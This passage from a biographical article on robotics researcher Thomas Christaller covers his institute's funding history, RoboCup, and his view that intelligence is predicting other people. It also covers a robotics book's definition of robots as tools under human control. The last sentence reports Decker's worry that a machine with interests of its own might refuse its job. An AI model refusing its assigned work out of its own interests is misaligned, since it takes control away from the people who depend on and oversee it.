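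By October 2000 two outside moderators, Professors Sommerlatte and Picot, had the job of producing a convincing plan for the merger. They presented it at a press conference announced in idw's *Wissenschafts-Pressekonferenz* (2000). The legal work was finished in 2001, and Tsichritzis joined Fraunhofer's executive board. In its own chronicle, the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft ranks the merger alongside the absorption of the East German institutes as the biggest change since its founding. The GMD institutes joined seven Fraunhofer institutes in a group for information and communication technology with 2,000 staff and an annual budget of more than 170 million euros.

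Christaller's group was probably better prepared for this than others at GMD, because by his own account it had already been living on outside money since the early 1990s. Even so, the institute needed several years to meet Fraunhofer's standard. Its accounts for 2005 and 2006, when its operating budget was a little over 9 million euros, show how it got there:

| Income of the institute, in million euros | 2005 | 2006 |
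|---|---|---|
| Companies | 2.65 | 3.18 |
| Federal and state projects | 1.05 | 1.29 |
| European Union projects | 0.75 | 1.69 |
| Other earnings | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Basic funding | 4.32 | 2.67 |

In 2005 the institute earned 53 per cent of its budget, compared with 63 per cent for Fraunhofer as a whole the year before. In 2006 the institute's share rose to 69 per cent, and Fraunhofer IAIS called it the most successful year in its history. The extra subsidy the institute needed to balance its books fell from 2.4 million euros to 140,000.

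More than half of the additional income came from the European Union, and less than a third from companies. So "earning more" mostly meant competing with other applicants for more public money. This is less of a break with basic research than "contract research" sounds, but somebody outside the institute still has to approve each project, and the funding ends with the project. GMD's expert-systems group had hired its staff on those terms in the 1980s.

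### RoboCup

RoboCup is an international robot football competition whose founders aimed to beat the human world champions by 2050. Football suits behaviour-based robots because the ball and the other players keep moving, so a robot that stops to plan loses the ball.

Christaller helped to organise the first RoboCup contest for humanoid robots, held in Fukuoka, Japan, in the summer of 2002. He came away with a sober view of what such machines could do. Honda's Asimo, the most famous of them, walked at about 20 centimetres a second and climbed stairs very slowly, and he suspected that a human operator was steering it at many of its public shows. The humanoid that Brooks had built at MIT ended at the hips and sat on a table, and programmers still had to work out each of its movements carefully. Helge Ritter, a colleague at Bielefeld, remarked that summer that it took some generosity to call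 what RoboCup robots did "football". Christaller later published on the lessons of the Fukuoka league and co-wrote overviews of the 2002 and 2003 competitions.

In Germany, RoboCup became part of SPP 1125, a national research programme on cooperating teams of mobile robots in dynamic environments. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded the programme, and Christaller was its spokesman. The research groups studied how robots perceive their surroundings, work together and control their behaviour, all of which service robots would later need to do. They used the RoboCup matches to compare their results. The DFG also lists two of Christaller's own projects in its priority programmes, one on fast behaviour-based robot teams and one on cooperating robots for partly structured outdoor areas.

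A shared competition has an advantage over the Black Knight experiment, because every team faces the same task on the same day in front of the others. But a match result does not show the effect of any single idea, since a team with a mediocre control method can win with better motors. At the 2005 German Open, for example, the Brainstormers Tribots from Osnabrück won the middle-size football league using a motor controller developed at Christaller's institute.

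The institute had organised the German Open every year since 2001, at a computer museum in Paderborn. In 2005 about 150 teams from 13 countries took part, with 700 participants in seven leagues. One league was for rescue robots, which had to find shop-window dummies in a model of an earthquake site and mark them on a digital map for human rescuers. The snake was intended for a similar job, but the entry Deutschland1 used KURT II, another of the institute's robots, and won awards for best mobility and greatest autonomy.

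Eight- to eighteen-year-olds could also enter a junior competition with football, rescue and dancing robots. This fitted in with Roberta, a project in which the institute wrote robotics courses meant to appeal especially to girls. One class built robot bees that passed on the position of a food source by dancing. In a national survey of 800 girls, 94 per cent said the lessons were great fun. Fraunhofer IAIS treated fun as the most important sign of successful learning, but the survey result doesn't show how much the girls learned. The institute also credited Roberta with a clear rise in the share of girls in the junior competition, which is better evidence that the courses appealed to them.

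### Fraunhofer IAIS

On 1 July 2006 Fraunhofer merged the institute with its Institute for Media Communication (IMK) to form the Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS). The new institute had more than 200 staff, and its two halves kept separate budgets until the end of the year. Christaller and Stefan Wrobel signed the foreword to its first annual report, which elsewhere calls Christaller the institute's head, so he did not step down at the merger.

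Robots were now a smaller part of a larger business. The foreword gives two examples of the institute's work, neither of them a robot. In the first, researchers had combined about 100,000 traffic counts to estimate how many people pass along some four million stretches of German street, and the advertising industry used the estimates to price poster sites. The second was software that let oil and gas companies explore their survey data in a virtual space. Robotics continued in two of the business fields, exploration and education. Education included VolksBot, a construction kit for mobile robots that the institute sold to universities, vocational colleges and training workshops.

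The members of the board of trustees included Bernd Reuse, Christaller's old opponent at the research ministry, who had by then retired.

In 2002, during the Fraunhofer years, Christaller also held a science policy post as a member of the scientific commission of the Wissenschaftsrat. It is unclear when he joined or left.

It is also unclear when he gave up the leadership of IAIS. The DFG still lists him at the institute's address, but the entry is undated. He published occasionally until 2011, and there is no record of a later post. Wrobel went on to lead the institute, which now has six departments. He and Dirk Hecker are part of its management.

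## What did he argue about intelligence, robots and society?

Christaller argued that human intelligence is at root the ability to predict what other people will do. He thought it developed in living bodies, among animals that knew each other as individuals, and that software alone could never reproduce it. His fullest account is a lecture he gave in Stuttgart in July 2002. It appears in *Die Zukunft des Menschen* (2002), the proceedings of a congress that the Akademie für Technikfolgenabschätzung in Baden-Württemberg, a state institute for technology assessment, organised for experts and the public. He was also advising governments at the time as a member of the Wissenschaftsrat, where he served from 1998 to 2004, according to a CV that Fraunhofer posted on idw in 2007.

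Christaller began by pointing out that the idea of intelligent machines is old. In the *Iliad*, the smith-god Hephaestus has bellows that work by themselves and golden maidens who can speak and reason. Later examples include Paracelsus's homunculus, Frankenstein's monster, and the golem that Rabbi Löw supposedly built to do rough housework and throw out visitors who interrupted his studies. Christaller thought that after so many stories and films, hardly anyone would be astonished if a laboratory produced an intelligent machine. He suspected that this mood helped explain why the American inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that machines would match human intelligence within a few decades.

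### Does intelligence need a body?

Christaller took his definition of AI from a textbook by Matthew Ginsberg, who described the field as the attempt to construct intelligent artefacts. Ginsberg compared this to building aeroplanes. Engineers left out birds' courtship, egg-laying and nest-building because they found that none of it matters for flying. Ginsberg thought AI researchers should likewise work out which human abilities have nothing to do with intelligence and leave them out, including how good people are at being people.

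Ginsberg also gave a more technical definition: AI is the attempt to build a physical symbol system that reliably passes the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human being in conversation. The idea of a physical symbol system comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. As Christaller explained it, their argument goes like this:

1. A program will run on any computer that has certain general properties. The make of the chip or the hard disk doesn't matter.
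2. The brain, as the physical basis of human intelligence, has comparable properties.
3. Researchers may therefore ignore the brain, just as programmers ignore the chip, and build intelligence as software.

BABYLON, which used objects and rules, belonged to this tradition. Christaller said in Stuttgart that he had realised about ten years earlier that treating intelligence purely as a software problem was a dead end. That would be around 1992, the year the book on BABYLON came out in English.

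He never said which of the three steps was wrong. His main objection was that nobody has ever observed natural intelligence in a dead organism or apart from a body. This is true, but it does little to show that intelligence needs a living body. Nobody had observed powered flight apart from an animal's body either, until people built machines that could fly in the nineteenth century.

Rolf Pfeifer, who worked on robots at the University of Zurich, had better arguments. He listed several basic problems of classical AI. One is symbol grounding. A program may connect the symbol "lamp" with "room" and "furniture", but those are also symbols, and nothing connects any of them to an actual lamp. Another is the frame problem, which is how to work out which of a program's many facts still hold after something has changed. Pfeifer thought that artificial neural networks solved some of these problems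 but not the fundamental ones, and that researchers had to study autonomous agents, which deal with their surroundings by themselves. Christaller was not alone, as Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard (2005) also described the use of biological ideas in robotics as an approach of its own in *New Robotics*.

### Predicting other people

Christaller thought that anyone who wanted to build intelligence had to ask why it exists, a question engineers don't normally ask. He reasoned that evolution works on what is already there, so whatever people can do now must have existed in rudimentary form in earlier animals, and something must have pushed it further. He proposed two pressures that might have done this.

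The first was a growing freedom of behaviour. As animals became able to do more things, their genes no longer fixed each behaviour in detail and supplied only a disposition, which learning filled in. His favourite example was greeting. People apparently have to greet each other when they meet, but they can do it by shaking hands, hugging or kneeling.

The second was personal relationships. Christaller pointed out that in a society like ours it matters enormously who the other individual is. Ants and bees live in anonymous societies, where members recognise each other by fairly simple signs and individuals are interchangeable. He made this point against the view of some AI researchers that robots modelled on ants had social intelligence.

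Both pressures made it harder for an individual to foresee what the others would do. Christaller's basic hypothesis was that people ordinarily use the word "intelligence" to mean the ability to predict human behaviour well. He asked the audience to imagine cooking with their partner. They would know what their partner was good at and roughly what their partner would do next. Christaller couldn't bake, but when he watched his wife crack eggs with something blunt, he expected bits of shell in the batter. He called such expectations prejudices, and thought they came true often enough to be useful.

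He explained language in the same way. Studies showed, he said, that about 60 per cent of everyday conversation was gossip, meaning stories about someone who is not there. Once people could talk about the absent, they could also talk about their dead ancestors, and so have traditions and a culture.

This is why he thought chess was the wrong model for AI. He thought AI had started at the top end of intelligence, when it should have started with what children learn in kindergarten, which Ginsberg had wanted to leave out. Karl Grammer, a behavioural researcher who had studied kindergarten children for about twelve years, called them "social engineers" who spend most of their time looking after their relationships. According to Grammer, their most important aim is to make their surroundings predictable, and Christaller took this to include the people around them.

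Even if Christaller was right about how intelligence arose, it doesn't follow that every intelligent system must arise in the same way. It is also doubtful that intelligence has a single origin. Winfield (2017), in *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?*, argued that animals and robots can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that no satisfactory definition covers all species. Hoffmann, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, wanted to recognise other kinds of intelligence, such as the octopus's. Most octopuses live alone, so their abilities can't come from knowing each other well. Christaller could answer that he was only explaining animals like us, but then his argument has less bearing on machines.

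He returned to the subject in 2007 with a one-page contribution to the German AI conference, *Artificial Intelligence Is Engineering Intelligence: Why Should We Care About Natural Intelligence?* (Christaller, 2007).

### Ritter and Weizenbaum reply

Helge Ritter, who spoke next, agreed with much of this. He dated the steps in evolution: nerve cells about 500 million years ago, primate groups whose members knew each other about 30 million, speech about 300,000, and chess only in the last 1,500 or so. AI, he said, had taken up these abilities in reverse order. He added that perception and movement had taken by far the longest to evolve, which suggests that they are the hard parts, even though people manage them without thinking.

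Ritter disagreed with Christaller about the need for a physical body. He said virtual reality gave robots a second place to develop, one with no counterpart in nature. For example, a simulated head is enough to imitate facial expressions and may even look more natural than a physical one. A simulated robot can fit a simulated wheel to a simulated car, which helps a factory plan a new production line without stopping the old one. Such robots have no batteries to charge or joints to wear out, and anyone can copy a good one at almost no cost and send it around the world in seconds. Ritter also expected "information robots" to sort through masses of knowledge as excavators move earth. He saw their beginnings in internet search programs, which have no body even in simulation.

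Ritter and Christaller disagreed less than it sounds. Ritter was talking about useful machines, and he expected AI to overtake people wherever a task could be narrowly defined, as in chess or formal reasoning. He did not predict that virtual robots would think like people. Like Christaller, he had little patience with colleagues who expected intelligence to come mainly from more and faster processors. After Edison, he said, someone might have thought that all future progress in lighting would come from more and bigger bulbs, but neon tubes, lasers and light-emitting diodes each work on a different principle.

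Joseph Weizenbaum, who had written the early conversation program ELIZA at MIT, was much angrier. Ritter had praised Rodney Brooks's robot dolls, which laughed and cried, as a way for children to practise looking after someone. Weizenbaum called this "a catastrophic mistake". He also objected to the idea that human beings are machines. He said this might be a valid explanation on one level, but people are social beings, who are human partly because other people treat them as human. He argued that anyone who came to see people as mediocre intelligent robots would be capable of doing anything to them.

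Little of this was aimed at Christaller. He had not recommended the dolls, and his account of intelligence also starts from people living among people. But Weizenbaum thought nobody could rebuild a human being by putting machine parts together, whereas Christaller said only that robotics was at the very beginning.

### How the argument looks in 2026

In Stuttgart, Christaller said that software alone would not produce intelligence as we understand it in humans. He did not say that software would fail at difficult intellectual work. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, five years before the lecture, and he argued that chess was a poor measure of human intelligence. He could have said the same of any harder game or puzzle that software has mastered since.

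Christaller could give this answer whatever software learned to do, so no result could ever count against him. But he did say that predicting people takes real intelligence, and that makes language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, a bigger problem for him than any chess computer. They start by learning to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, nearly all of it written by people and much of it about other people who are not there, which is close to what he meant by gossip. He might reply that the software relies on the experience of writers who had bodies, and perhaps it does, but then it doesn't need a body of its own.

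Training a model on a task does not prove that it can do the task well, and Christaller set a demanding standard. He had in mind predicting what someone you know well will do in your kitchen when something has just gone wrong. A fair test would ask a language model and a person's close friend to predict what that person will do next.

His argument has aged badly as advice on where to start, though. The developers of language models began with text written largely by adults, not with kindergarten, and software did not turn out to be a dead end. Christaller also called Kurzweil's forecasts "more than optimistic" and thought they were wrong, because Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec confused technical development with biological systems. He didn't say which forecasts he meant. Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that machines would reach the human level by 2029, looks far less rash now than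 it did in 2002.

He was closer to right about robots. Bellon (2025) noted in a December talk in Heilbronn, *Roboterbilder im öffentlichen Diskurs*, that most people still had no real experience of robots in their own lives. This fits Christaller's warning that the physical side would take a long time, although it shows how widely robots have spread rather than what the best ones can do.

### Robots as tools

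Christaller said almost nothing about risks in the Stuttgart lecture, although its title mentioned the "opportunities and risks" of AI. He had dealt with them elsewhere. In 1996 he co-edited *Die Technik auf dem Weg zur Seele* ("Technology on the way to the soul"), a book on research at the interface between brain and computer. In 1999 Christaller, Furbach and colleagues commented in *Künstliche Intelligenz* on Ingo Ruhmann's article about military AI, *Die militärische Seite der KI* (1999). According to the CV on idw, Christaller had been a co-founder and main editor of that journal between 1985 and 1992, a larger role than Günter credited him with in the anniversary issue.

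The main work is *Robotik* (Christaller, Decker, Gilsbach and colleagues, 2001), a 280-page book on what robots would mean for human action in the society of the future. Christaller wrote it with seven colleagues: the roboticists Gerd Hirzinger and Gerhard Schweitzer, the neurosurgeon Joachim Gilsbach, the philosopher Dieter Sturma, the health economist Karl Lauterbach, the legal scholar Erich Schweighofer, and Michael Decker, who worked on technology assessment. Lauterbach later became federal health minister, and Schweighofer later sat on the Österreichischer Rat für Robotik und Künstliche Intelligenz, which advises the Austrian government. The book has chapters on law and on the health economics of robots and telemedicine, and ends with recommendations. Its positions are the group's, so they can't all be attributed to Christaller personally.

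The group defined robots as "sensorimotor machines for extending the human capacity to act". They consist of mechanical and electronic parts, sensors and computer-based controls. They differ from other machines in having more degrees of freedom (independent ways to move) and more varied behaviour.

The German engineers' association VDI had a narrower definition that covered only industrial robots, which it described as freely programmable machines with several axes that handle or manufacture things. The group's definition also covers surgical and sewer robots. It excludes Ritter's information robots because they have no moving parts. A modern washing machine also has sensors, a motor and a computer, and is excluded only because its range of behaviour is limited. The definition sets no threshold for how varied a robot's behaviour must be.

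More importantly, it includes a purpose. A robot is there to extend what people can do, so by definition it is a tool. The group's account of autonomy follows the same line, with three levels:

- **Technical autonomy** is complex automation. The machine controls its own actions within a certain range of movement.
- **Personal autonomy** belongs to people. They act for reasons, which need not be moral or even especially sensible, and what they do is in principle unpredictable. Plans for one's own life are a typical case.
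- **Ideal autonomy** would exist if people acted on moral grounds alone and all their actions fitted together. The models are Rousseau's social contract and Kant's kingdom of ends.

A robot that drills into a hip bone and slows down by itself when the bone gets harder has technical autonomy. The patient exercises personal autonomy when she puts off the operation because she wants to go sailing first, and no improvement to the drill would bring the robot any closer to that.

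The second level seems to conflict with the Stuttgart lecture. In 2001 Christaller put his name to the view that human action is in principle unpredictable, but in 2002 he called predicting it the root of intelligence. The two views can be reconciled, since a guess about what one's partner in the kitchen will do can be good without being certain. He didn't discuss the apparent conflict in the lecture.

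Decker later presented two recommendations in *Entscheidungen und Verantwortung im OP der Zukunft* (Decker, 2021), a talk on surgery. They probably come from the book's final chapter, though he did not name their source. The first was to promote "expansion robots"; his example was the Da Vinci surgical system. The second was that people must keep the right to set the goals. To take responsibility for a robot, they must be able to understand it, foresee what it will do and influence it. If a robot can make some decisions itself, the people affected should know this and consent, openly or tacitly. In medical treatment and care, a refusal should count as a veto.

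Tacit consent is a weak safeguard for someone on an operating table, and the veto makes up for it only if the patient knows there is something to refuse. The link between responsibility and control is more convincing, because it would be unfair to blame a surgeon for a movement she could neither foresee nor stop.

Later writers still used the definition, at least in German. Krüger (2009), in *Robotik und Ethik*, a diploma thesis from Potsdam, presented it as one in use among scientists. Decker quoted it in *Im Wettbewerb mit Robotern?* (2017), a talk in Vienna on whether robots would take over people's work. He distinguished between what a robot can replace technically, economically, legally and ethically. These two uses are not much evidence of wide influence, because Krüger was a student and Decker had been Christaller's co-author.

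By then learning machines had made the requirement of foreseeable behaviour harder to meet. Decker's example was AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016 with moves that professionals at first took for mistakes. Such surprises are enjoyable in a board game, but in his talk on surgery Decker asked where else people would accept them. He also asked how anybody could guarantee that a machine that keeps learning at work will still do the important things properly. He left both questions open, but he firmly held that a machine should not have interests of its own, because it might then refuse to do its job.
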